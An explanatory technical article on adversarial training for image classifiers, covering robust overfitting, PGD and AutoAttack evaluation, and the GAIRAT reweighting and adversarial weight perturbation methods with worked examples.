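# Geometry-aware adversarial training and adversarial weight perturbation

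## Adversarial training on perturbed inputs and why it overfits

An image classifier that labels ordinary photographs almost perfectly can fail when someone alters the pixels very slightly, in a pattern chosen to fool that particular network. People usually cannot see the difference. Adversarial training makes a neural network harder to fool by training it on images altered in this way. At every step, the training images are altered to fool the current version of the network, which then learns from them with their correct labels.

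Adversarial training works up to a point, but robustness on the training images carries over poorly to new ones, and after a while further training reduces robustness on new images. Two methods published in 2020 and 2021 were designed to fix this. Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) changes how much each training example counts. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) trains the network against harmful changes to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as well as to its inputs.

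### Adversarial examples and the epsilon-ball

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model misclassifies it. Most of the work described here measures the change by its largest effect on any single pixel value, a measure known as the $\ell_\infty$ norm. All the images within distance $\epsilon$ of an original image $x$ make up the epsilon-ball around it:

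$$\{x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

An attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$. The usual test dataset is CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks. The limit there is usually $\epsilon = 8/255$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker can shift each one by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. Some papers write 0.031, which is nearly the same.

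A robust accuracy figure means little without the perturbation limit at which it was measured. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so no classifier could really have achieved that accuracy.

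A classifier divides the space of possible images into one region per class, and the decision boundary is the surface where those regions meet. A correctly classified image has an adversarial example whenever the boundary cuts through its epsilon-ball. A robust network therefore has to keep its boundary outside whole balls, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating single points. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against strong attacks, the networks predicted the same class for every image.

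### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

A network computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. It is near zero when the network assigns the correct class a probability near 1, and it grows without bound as that probability approaches zero.

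Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues put a second optimisation inside the first:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change $\delta_i$ that raises the loss on each image most. The outer minimisation trains the network to reduce that loss. If the worst-case loss on an image is close to zero, no allowed change fools the network on that image, even one found by a future attack. But nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network at this scale, so in practice the guarantee is only as good as the attack used to approximate the maximum.

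That attack is nearly always projected gradient descent (PGD). It begins at a random point in the epsilon-ball and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\!\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right)$$

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells the attacker how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value.
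2. Keep only the sign of each entry, so that every pixel value has a direction, up or down.
3. Move each value by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Project. Wherever a value has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original, pull it back to the limit.

With a limit of eight levels and steps of two, a pixel value that starts at its original level and always moves in the same direction reaches the limit after four steps. PGD-10 takes ten steps, and each needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, which is why adversarial training requires so much computation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) requires less because it takes a single full-size step, but Mądry and colleagues found that at large limits, networks trained with it overfit to the narrow set of examples it produces and gained no robustness against PGD.

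After PGD finishes, the weights are updated with an ordinary training step on the loss at the attacked images. By Danskin's theorem, this step reduces the worst-case loss if the attack found the true maximum and the loss is smooth, but neither condition holds for real networks. The evidence that the method still works is empirical. Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training, and when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% against 20-step PGD, while the same kind of network reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training.

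### TRADES and MART

Two variants of the loss come up throughout the later literature. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into the share of inputs that the model gets wrong anyway and the share that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

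$$\mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) + \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

The first term is cross-entropy on the clean image $x$. The second penalises any difference between the output probability distributions on $x$ and on its attacked version $x'$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The factor $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. When Zhang and colleagues increased it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

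*Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou et al., 2020) introduces MART, which keeps cross-entropy on the attacked image and adds a term that lowers the probability of the most likely wrong class. It also includes a KL term like that of TRADES, but weights it for each example by $1 - p_y(x)$, so that it counts most where the network gives the clean image's correct class a low probability. An experiment on two equal-sized subsets of the training data, one that a first network had misclassified and one that it had classified correctly, motivated this design. Leaving the misclassified images unattacked during retraining sharply reduced the final robustness, while leaving the correctly classified ones unattacked had little effect.

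### Robust overfitting

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), using the PGD-10 attack for both training and testing. The trained network correctly classified 84% of the attacked training images and 43% of the attacked test images. This robust generalization gap is 41 percentage points, whereas ordinary training leaves a gap of under 10 points between training and test accuracy on clean images.

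Training and test robust accuracy stayed close together until about epoch 100, when the schedule cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by a factor of ten. Test robust accuracy peaked soon after, at epoch 103, and then declined while training robust accuracy kept rising.

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this pattern robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. The table shows their error rates converted to robust accuracies against $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

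| Dataset | Limit | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

This surprised people because test accuracy in deep learning usually keeps improving with longer training, even for huge networks. Rice and colleagues tested several obvious remedies. Models trained with smoother learning-rate schedules still overfitted and reached a lower peak robust accuracy. Wider networks were more robust overall but showed the same decline. Penalties on large weights, and augmentations that mask or blend training images, did no better on their own than early stopping. Only adding 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels and also stopping early clearly helped, raising a PreAct ResNet-18's robust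 accuracy to 59.8%, compared with about 53% for early stopping alone.

Robust overfitting also depends on the size of the attack. In the experiments of *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the decline was severe at larger perturbation limits and much milder at 2/255. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still lists robust overfitting as a central failure mode of adversarial training.

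### Early stopping, "best" and "last"

Early stopping keeps the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the highest robustness on held-out images. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images to choose the checkpoint and reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set. Choosing it on the test set itself, which is strictly speaking invalid, gave 53.3%.

Early stopping alone changed the ranking of methods. With the same architecture and the same 20-step attack, plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the 56.6% originally reported for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. They concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the recent gains over plain adversarial training.

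That may be too harsh on the newer methods. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* notes that the published TRADES code also stops early, one epoch after the learning rate drops. It also notes that the two sets of experiments differed in other settings, including the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and how PGD picks its starting point. Such details alone can cause a difference of a point or two between papers.

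Papers on robust overfitting therefore usually report two robust accuracies. "Best" is the highest accuracy of any checkpoint during training, and "last" is the accuracy at the end (or an average over the final few epochs). The difference between them measures the overfitting. A method can reduce this difference by raising "last" by ten points without improving "best", which is what mainly matters to someone who can stop training early.

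### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

Every robust accuracy so far was measured against PGD, which can miss adversarial examples that exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. Seven relied on gradient masking, which leaves adversarial examples in place but keeps the gradients from leading an attacker to them, for instance by adding a step without a usable derivative or by randomising the inputs. Attacks designed to get around the masking broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Athalye and colleagues found no such masking in PGD-based adversarial training.

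They also listed signs that something is wrong with the gradients: a one-step attack beats a multi-step one, an attacker who sees only the network's outputs beats one with full access to the network, or random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD misses.

Masking can also arise by accident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace one route through the gradient of cross-entropy:

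$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When a network is extremely confident, $p_y$ is almost 1 and every other $p_i$ is almost 0, so all the coefficients nearly vanish and the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces this effect without changing the network's predictions. On one published CIFAR-10 model, the gradient was zero at almost every pixel, and Croce and Hein got a far more accurate estimate of its robustness from PGD by dividing the logits by a constant.

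Their remedy, AutoAttack, is now the standard test. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune them to a particular defence:

- APGD-CE is PGD on cross-entropy with an automatic step size, which starts large and halves when progress stalls.
- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with another loss, the difference of logits ratio. This loss divides one gap between logits by another, so rescaling the logits cancels out. The attack tries nine wrong classes in turn.
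- FAB (in its targeted form) looks for the smallest change that carries the image across the decision boundary.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes and watches the output scores, for up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if it withstands all four attacks in AutoAttack. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that have no random components. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. Well-known adversarially trained networks lost much less. The network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.0% to 44.0%, and TRADES from 56.4% to 53.1%. A loss of a few points is normal when a model is tested with AutoAttack instead of PGD, but a drop of ten or more suggests that the original attack missed many adversarial examples. AutoAttack can miss them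 too, and Croce and Hein offer it as a minimum test for new defences.

### Two diagnoses

Researchers have proposed many explanations for robust overfitting since 2020. Some attribute it to noisy labels. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites other explanations based on training dynamics or on limits on what a network can express. GAIRAT and AWP each start from a different explanation.

In *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT, 2020), Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues attribute overfitting to giving all training examples equal weight. They argue that fitting the whole ball around an image uses far more of a network's capacity than fitting the image alone. Networks that easily memorise clean CIFAR-10 still made errors on adversarial training data after 100 epochs. Images far from the decision boundary are hard to attack, and their number grows as training succeeds. In their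 account, equal weighting lets these safe images outweigh the vulnerable ones near the boundary, which leads to overfitting. The training curves support the claim about capacity, but the claim that safe images cause the overfitting is a conjecture. A newer result also complicates the remedy of giving vulnerable images more weight. A theorem in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) shows that, in a training set mixing normal and hard examples, clean accuracy on hard test examples rises as the number of hard training examples grows, but robust accuracy on them falls. If hard examples are largely the ones near the boundary, giving them more weight could reduce robustness.

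AWP is based on the weight loss landscape, which is the adversarial loss as a function of the model's weights. The landscape is flat where small weight changes barely raise the loss and sharp where they raise it a lot. Test images produce a slightly different landscape from training images. This mismatch has little effect on the test loss at a flat point, but can raise it a lot at the bottom of a narrow valley. Wu and colleagues plotted the landscape every 20 epochs and found it flat before test robustness peaked and increasingly sharp afterwards. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured flatness numerically and found the same pattern, so early stopping in effect selects a flatter point.

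This is a correlation, and sharpness might be a symptom of overfitting rather than its cause. Flatness alone is also not enough for high test robustness. Among the methods Wu and colleagues compared, early-stopped adversarial training had the flattest landscape but not the highest test robustness, because it had stopped when the network withstood attacks on only about 60% of its training images. They designed AWP to keep the landscape flat while training continues to the end.

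## Geometry-aware training: weighting examples by distance to the decision boundary

GAIRAT uses the same input attack as ordinary adversarial training and changes only how each example's loss is weighted in the sum that training minimises. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* calls an image "attackable" if PGD can push it across the decision boundary in a few steps, and "guarded" if PGD needs many. GAIRAT weights the losses so that attackable images dominate the sum and guarded images contribute almost nothing.

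### The capacity argument

The case for weighting examples unequally rests on the claim that adversarial training strains a network's capacity, roughly how complicated a function it can fit. To test this, Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with PGD-10 and recorded the error on the training images.

In one set of runs they fixed the perturbation limit at 8/255 and varied the size of the network. Adding many more parameters lowered the error on the attacked images only by a small factor, and even ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, did not bring it to zero. In the other set they kept ResNet-18 and varied the limit from 1/255 to 16/255. Slightly larger limits markedly raised the error on attacked training images, and at 16/255 the network fit even the clean training images poorly.

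They attribute the strain to the size of the ball around each image, which they say grows exponentially with the number of pixel values $d$ (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image), as $(1+\epsilon)^d$. This formula is loose. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the volume of the epsilon-ball is $(2\epsilon)^d$, which is vanishingly small at $\epsilon = 8/255$, so the training errors are better evidence than the volume.

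Later work weakens the premise that adversarially trained networks lack capacity. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a WRN-28-10, a 28-layer network ten times wider than the standard design, at the same perturbation limit of 8/255. Both plain adversarial training and TRADES reached almost 100% accuracy on the attacked training images. With random labels, TRADES still fitted nearly all the attacked images. Plain adversarial training failed to converge, which they traced to unstable gradients rather than a lack of capacity. It did converge when they started with the clean loss and gradually introduced the adversarial loss.

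These results do not flatly contradict the GAIRAT experiments, because Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues say that near-zero error takes either a very large network or long enough training. Too little training time may have limited their 100-epoch runs as much as too little capacity. A shortage of capacity would justify giving up on fitting some images, whereas slow training would only justify more updates on the hard ones.

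Dong and colleagues also explain robust overfitting differently. They argue that a label expressing complete certainty can be wrong for attacked versions of images that naturally lie close to the boundary, and that a network overfits by memorising these labels. If so, giving boundary examples extra weight could make overfitting worse. Researchers have since tested directly whether these examples matter most.

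### Which images count as attackable

Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues tested whether resistance to PGD reflects distance from the decision boundary. They sampled 1,000 training images from each class and counted the PGD steps needed to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on each one. They then projected the network's ten logits for each image onto a plane. Images that took few steps mostly lay where two classes met, while those that took more lay deeper inside their own class. Cat images overlapped more with dog images than with ship images. The plots are only indirect evidence that step count reflects distance from the boundary, because they show distance in the network's output space rather than in pixel space.

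During ordinary adversarial training, the average of this same step count over all 50,000 training images jumped at epoch 30, when the learning rate first dropped, and kept rising afterwards. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the build-up of safe images that they blame for robust overfitting.

### Counting kappa inside the attack

GAIRAT puts a weight $\omega$ on each term of the outer sum:

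$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega(x_i, y_i)\, L(\theta,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

As before, $\delta_i$ is the change that PGD finds. The weights are non-negative and average 1. Among images that the network classifies correctly, the weight must not increase with distance from the boundary.

The objective does not specify how to weight clean images that the network already misclassifies. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues mention that one could discard those far from the boundary as outliers, but they do not address outliers further and give all misclassified images large weights. A mislabelled training image would therefore tend to get one of the largest weights, at least until the network had memorised the wrong label.

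Computing the exact distance from an image to the boundary of a deep network is impractical. GAIRAT substitutes the geometry value $\kappa$ (kappa), which it counts while PGD is running:

1. Start from the clean image with $\kappa = 0$.
2. Check the network's prediction for the current image. If it is correct, add 1 to $\kappa$.
3. Take one ordinary PGD step, including the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until PGD has taken all $K$ steps, then pass on the attacked image and $\kappa$.

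An image that the network misclassifies before any attack has $\kappa = 0$, and one that crosses the boundary on the third step normally has $\kappa = 3$. PGD continues after the crossing, so the network trains on the same attacked image that ordinary adversarial training would use. Counting the steps takes no extra passes through the network, because each PGD step already produces a prediction. The check for misclassification comes before each step, so an image that crosses only on the last of ten steps gets $\kappa = 10$, the same as one that never crosses.

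Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues treat $\kappa$ times the step size as the approximate distance to the decision boundary. This can hold only for the first few steps, because at the usual settings a pixel value can reach its limit after four. After that, PGD mostly searches along the surface of the ball without getting further from the clean image, so the difference between $\kappa = 5$ and $\kappa = 9$ reflects how long the search took more than how far away the boundary is.

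### From kappa to a weight

The standard weight formula uses the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1:

$$\omega = \frac{1 + \tanh\!\big(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the weight is close to 1 for small $\kappa$, falls to one half at $\kappa = K/2$ and is close to 0 at $\kappa = K$. A negative $\lambda$ moves the drop to smaller $\kappa$. With $K = 10$, $\lambda = -1$ moves the halfway point from five steps to four. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, every weight becomes 1, and the published GAIRAT code uses that setting to reproduce ordinary adversarial training.

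GAIRAT then divides each weight by the total for the mini-batch, the small group of images behind a single update, so that the weights in the batch sum to 1. Take a batch of four images with $K = 10$ and $\lambda = 0$:

| $\kappa$ | Value inside tanh | Raw weight | Normalised weight | Weight in ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
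| 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 10 | −5 | 0.00005 | 0.00002 | 0.25 |

The image that withstood all ten steps contributes almost nothing to the update. The image that was wrong from the start and the one that lasted three steps count almost equally. Most of the change happens in the middle of the range, where the raw weight falls from 0.88 at $\kappa = 4$ to 0.12 at $\kappa = 6$, so in practice the formula comes close to either keeping or dropping each image.

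An image's normalised weight also depends on the rest of its batch. Suppose that 28 images in a batch of 128 have $\kappa = 0$ and the other 100 have $\kappa = 10$. The 28 get almost all the weight, and each counts about four and a half times as much as in ordinary adversarial training. If all 128 images had $\kappa = 10$, normalisation would make their weights equal. An update can therefore depend almost entirely on far fewer images than the batch contains, especially late in training. Wu and colleagues trained a network without reweighting, and by the end it correctly classified 84% of its attacked training images. Nearly all of those images would have had weights close to zero under this formula.

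The formula has no derivation, and Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues call the best choice of weights an open question. They also tried a linear function, $1 - \kappa/(K+1)$, and a gentler S-curve. All three reduced clean accuracy by about the same amount, and the tanh version gave the highest robust accuracy against PGD-20. Lowering $\lambda$ raised this robust accuracy further but reduced clean accuracy more. These comparisons used PGD for both training and testing, and GAIRAT's results differ greatly under other attacks.

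### The burn-in period

An untrained network has no meaningful decision boundary, so the number of steps needed to cross it carries little information. GAIRAT therefore starts with a burn-in period in which every example has a weight of 1. In most of Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues' runs, the burn-in period ended when the learning rate first dropped, such as after 30 of 100 epochs for ResNet-18 and after 60 of 120 for a wider network. Robust overfitting begins at about the same point.

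Much of a GAIRAT run is thus ordinary adversarial training. When Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues shortened the burn-in, robust accuracy against PGD-20 rose and clean accuracy fell slightly. Lengthening it moved the results towards those of ordinary adversarial training.

### Why not let the loss set the weights?

In ordinary training with cross-entropy, difficult images already contribute more to the updates than easy ones, without any added weights. The support vector machine, an older type of classifier, takes this further. Its usual loss is exactly zero for points far enough on the correct side of the boundary, so only the support vectors, the points near the boundary or across it, determine where the boundary lies.

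Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues argue that adversarial training disables this mechanism, a problem they call the "blocking effect". A network that keeps training on the highest-loss image in each ball learns to prevent such images from arising, so the size of the loss becomes a poorer guide to which images matter. This would also affect methods that use loss to identify hard examples, such as focal loss, which shrinks the loss on examples the network already classifies confidently. GAIRAT instead measures difficulty by the progress of the attack.

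They argue for the blocking effect but do not measure how well the loss separates images during adversarial training. A recent experiment appears to support their argument. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, once with a perturbation limit of 0.1 and once with 0.2. Under a 20-step attack, the two versions had very similar loss curves and their average final losses differed by only 0.05, although their robust accuracies at the larger limit were 8% and 68%. The number of steps to misclassification, which is nearly the same measure as $\kappa$, separated them more clearly.

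But the experiment lends little support to the blocking effect. Durgule recorded the loss curves at the smaller limit, where the robust accuracies were 73% and 75%, so similar losses are expected. The experiment also compares whole networks, while GAIRAT needs to rank images within one network.

MART also uses weights, but it applies them to its KL term, whereas GAIRAT weights the cross-entropy on the attacked image. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues tried GAIRAT's weights in both places. Substituting them for MART's own factor on the KL term had little effect, but applying them to the cross-entropy part of MART's loss, in a variant called GAIR-MART, improved robust accuracy against PGD-20. If $\kappa$ simply identified the images that matter, one might expect some benefit in both places.

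### Friendly adversarial training

Friendly adversarial training (FAT) changes the attack and weights all examples equally. PGD pushes every image towards the highest loss it can find, even after the network has misclassified it. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue that this carries some attacked images deep into the region of another class, where they mix with that class's own images and become very hard to fit, a problem they call cross-over mixture. In a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, the internal representations of the two classes overlapped heavily under a full 20-step attack, but much less when the attack stopped at the first misclassification.

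FAT therefore looks for an image that the network gets wrong, but only just:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \arg\min_{\|\tilde{x} - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, \tilde{x}, y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta, \tilde{x}, y_i) - \min_{y} L(\theta, \tilde{x}, y) \ge \rho$$

The constraint requires the loss for the correct class to exceed the loss for some wrong class by at least $\rho$. FAT trains on the lowest-loss image that satisfies this constraint. If PGD finds no misclassified image, FAT trains on the highest-loss image PGD found, as in standard adversarial training.

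The implementation is PGD that stops $\tau$ steps after the network first misclassifies the image. With $\tau = 0$ it stops immediately, and with $\tau = K$ it is ordinary PGD. As Zhang and colleagues raised $\tau$, clean accuracy kept falling, while robust accuracy rose until about $\tau = 2$ and then levelled off. Stopping early also saves backward passes. The average number of steps grew during training as the network became harder to fool, so the attacks became more difficult automatically. Zhang and colleagues compare this to curriculum learning, in which training moves from easy tasks to hard ones.

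They conclude that a network can gain robustness without losing accuracy on clean images. Stronger tests suggest a modest trade-off between the two. In *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested FAT on a ResNet-18 and measured 88.0% clean accuracy and 43.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 84.9% and 44.9% for ordinary adversarial training. With a wider network and PGD from five random starts, Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues found that robust accuracy dropped by five points at the best checkpoints but hardly at all at the end of training.

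### GAIR-FAT and GAIR-TRADES

GAIR-FAT counts $\kappa$ inside the early-stopped attack and applies the same tanh weights. Early stopping makes the attack milder on images that are easy to attack, but the weighting makes those images count for more in the loss.

In Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 runs, FAT with small values of $\tau$ showed no robust overfitting, and adding the weights brought no benefit. When they let $\tau$ grow to 6 during training, slight overfitting appeared, and the weights improved robust accuracy against PGD-20. They take this as support for their account, in which the network gains robustness more slowly under milder attacks, so fewer guarded images accumulate and crowd out the rest. It is equally possible that milder attacks simply cause less overfitting, as smaller perturbation limits do.

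TRADES needs a different arrangement. Its attack makes the outputs on the clean and attacked images differ as much as possible and does not use the label. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues reason that the label information comes from the clean images, so GAIR-TRADES puts the weight on the clean cross-entropy:

$$\omega_i\, \mathrm{CE}(p(x_i), y_i) + \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_i)\,\|\,p(x_i')\big)$$

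The attack loop still counts $\kappa$ by checking predictions against the label. The KL term, which penalises sensitivity to attack, stays unweighted. GAIR-TRADES therefore puts more weight on classifying attackable images correctly before they are attacked, which is not quite what the capacity argument supports.

### The first objection to kappa

Wang and colleagues objected that $\kappa$ is too coarse and depends too much on the path PGD takes. With a ten-step attack, $\kappa$ can take only eleven values. They found that a small share of the images at the maximum of 10, supposedly the safest, were still vulnerable. The weight formula gives every image in this group almost no weight, so the network hardly trains on the vulnerable ones.

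Wang and colleagues illustrated the path problem by running 50-step attacks on one image. Ordinary PGD stopped making progress at about step 14 and never fooled the network, so the image received the maximum score of 50. An attack with momentum and an adjustable step size followed a very similar path at first but kept making progress and succeeded at about step 15. Whether the image counted as thoroughly guarded or fairly attackable therefore depended on the version of PGD. One image does not show how common such errors are, but they also compared $\kappa$ across the CIFAR-10 training set with the gap between the network's probability for the correct class and for its strongest rival. The typical gap was much the same for images with $\kappa = 7$ and $\kappa = 9$, and gaps varied widely among images with the same $\kappa$.

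Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, repeat the objection about the path and cite GAIRAT's weakness against AutoAttack as evidence. Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues (2021) had already reported that a GAIRAT network was vulnerable to attacks that rescale its logits. Neither finding shows that $\kappa$ causes the weakness, because weights that nearly remove most of the training images could cause it even if they came from a perfect measure of distance.

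## Adversarial weight perturbation: training against worst-case changes to the weights

AWP counts every example equally in the loss and adds a second attack, on the network's weights. Before each update, it shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the adversarial loss. It then computes the training gradient at the shifted weights and applies it to the original ones. This trains the network to classify attacked images correctly even when its weights change slightly.

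### From flatness to perturbed weights

Papers on weight perturbation usually write the weights as $w$ instead of $\theta$. Let $L_{\text{adv}}(w)$ be the loss that ordinary adversarial training minimises, averaged over the attacked training images. To this loss, *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* adds a term for flatness, which is the amount by which the loss rises when the weights shift by $v$:

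$$\min_w \; \Big\{ L_{\text{adv}}(w) + \big[L_{\text{adv}}(w+v) - L_{\text{adv}}(w)\big] \Big\} \;=\; \min_w \; L_{\text{adv}}(w+v)$$

The two copies of $L_{\text{adv}}(w)$ cancel, so minimising the loss plus the flatness term is the same as minimising the loss at the shifted weights. Suppose one network has a loss of 0.9 that rises to 1.5 under the shift, and another has a loss of 1.0 that rises only to 1.2. The second network is better under the AWP objective, even though its ordinary adversarial loss is higher. The flatness term has no separate coefficient, so the size of $v$ determines how much flatness counts.

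The shift could be random noise, which researchers had long added to weights during training. But a small random shift barely changes the adversarial loss, so Wu and colleagues chose the worst shift within a set $\mathcal{V}$ of small ones:

$$\min_w \; \max_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \; L_{\text{adv}}(w+v), \qquad L_{\text{adv}}(w+v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(w+v,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

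A conference reviewer of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* doubted that the bracketed difference measures flatness, because training could shrink it by raising $L_{\text{adv}}(w)$ instead of lowering $L_{\text{adv}}(w+v)$. The reviewer suggested using its absolute value or square.

Choosing the worst $v$ largely answers this objection. The set $\mathcal{V}$ includes $v = 0$, so the worst-case loss is never below $L_{\text{adv}}(w)$, the difference is never negative, and taking its absolute value would change nothing. Raising $L_{\text{adv}}(w)$ alone would shrink the difference but leave the sum of the two terms, which training minimises, unchanged. This reasoning assumes the true maximum, which AWP only approximates.

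### One perturbation for the whole batch

Each input change $\delta_i$ appears in only one term of the sum, so PGD can attack each image separately, but the weight change $v$ appears in every term. Wu and colleagues describe the input attack as a "local" worst case for one example and the weight attack as a "global" worst case over many examples.

They also remark that the two maximisations are not exchangeable. This needs some care, because an exact search over $v$ and all the $\delta_i$ together would reach the same maximum in either order. What nobody can do is move the maximum over $v$ inside the sum, since each example would then get a weight change of its own. An invented case with one weight and two images shows the difference:

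| Change to the weight | Loss on image A | Loss on image B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| +0.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.10 |
| −0.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.00 |

The worst shared change is +0.1, with an average loss of 1.10. If each image could have its own change, the worst changes would be +0.1 for A and −0.1 for B, with an average loss of 1.35. A shared perturbation is the weaker attack because a change that raises the loss on one image often lowers it on another. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) state in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* that the rise in loss under separate perturbations is always at least as large as under a shared one.

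Separate weight perturbations would also be very inefficient. A network can process a batch of different images in one pass, but only with one set of weights, so giving each of $N$ examples its own perturbation requires $N$ different copies of the network.

### A limit relative to each layer

For pixels, the same limit $\epsilon$ makes sense everywhere because every pixel value has the same range. Weights have no such common scale, and their typical size differs from layer to layer. AWP therefore limits the change in each layer $l$ to a fraction $\gamma$ of the norm (the overall length) of that layer's weights:

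$$\|v_l\| \le \gamma\, \|w_l\|$$

Wu and colleagues mostly set $\gamma$ to 0.005 or 0.01, so a layer's weights can move by 0.5% or 1% of their length.

A second reason comes from the ReLU, the usual nonlinear function in these networks. It outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying the input by 10 multiplies the output by 10. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 therefore leaves the network's output unchanged.

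A tiny network with one weight in each of two layers, $f(x) = w_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$, computes exactly the same function with weights $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 1)$ as with $(10, 0.1)$. If an attacker can change each weight by up to 0.1, lowering $w_2$ from 1 to 0.9 reduces the first network's output by 10%, while lowering $w_2$ from 0.1 to 0 makes the second network's output zero for every input. The same function would look fairly flat in one form and very sharp in the other. If the attacker can instead change each weight by up to 1% of its size, lowering $w_2$ as far as possible reduces the output by 1% in both networks.

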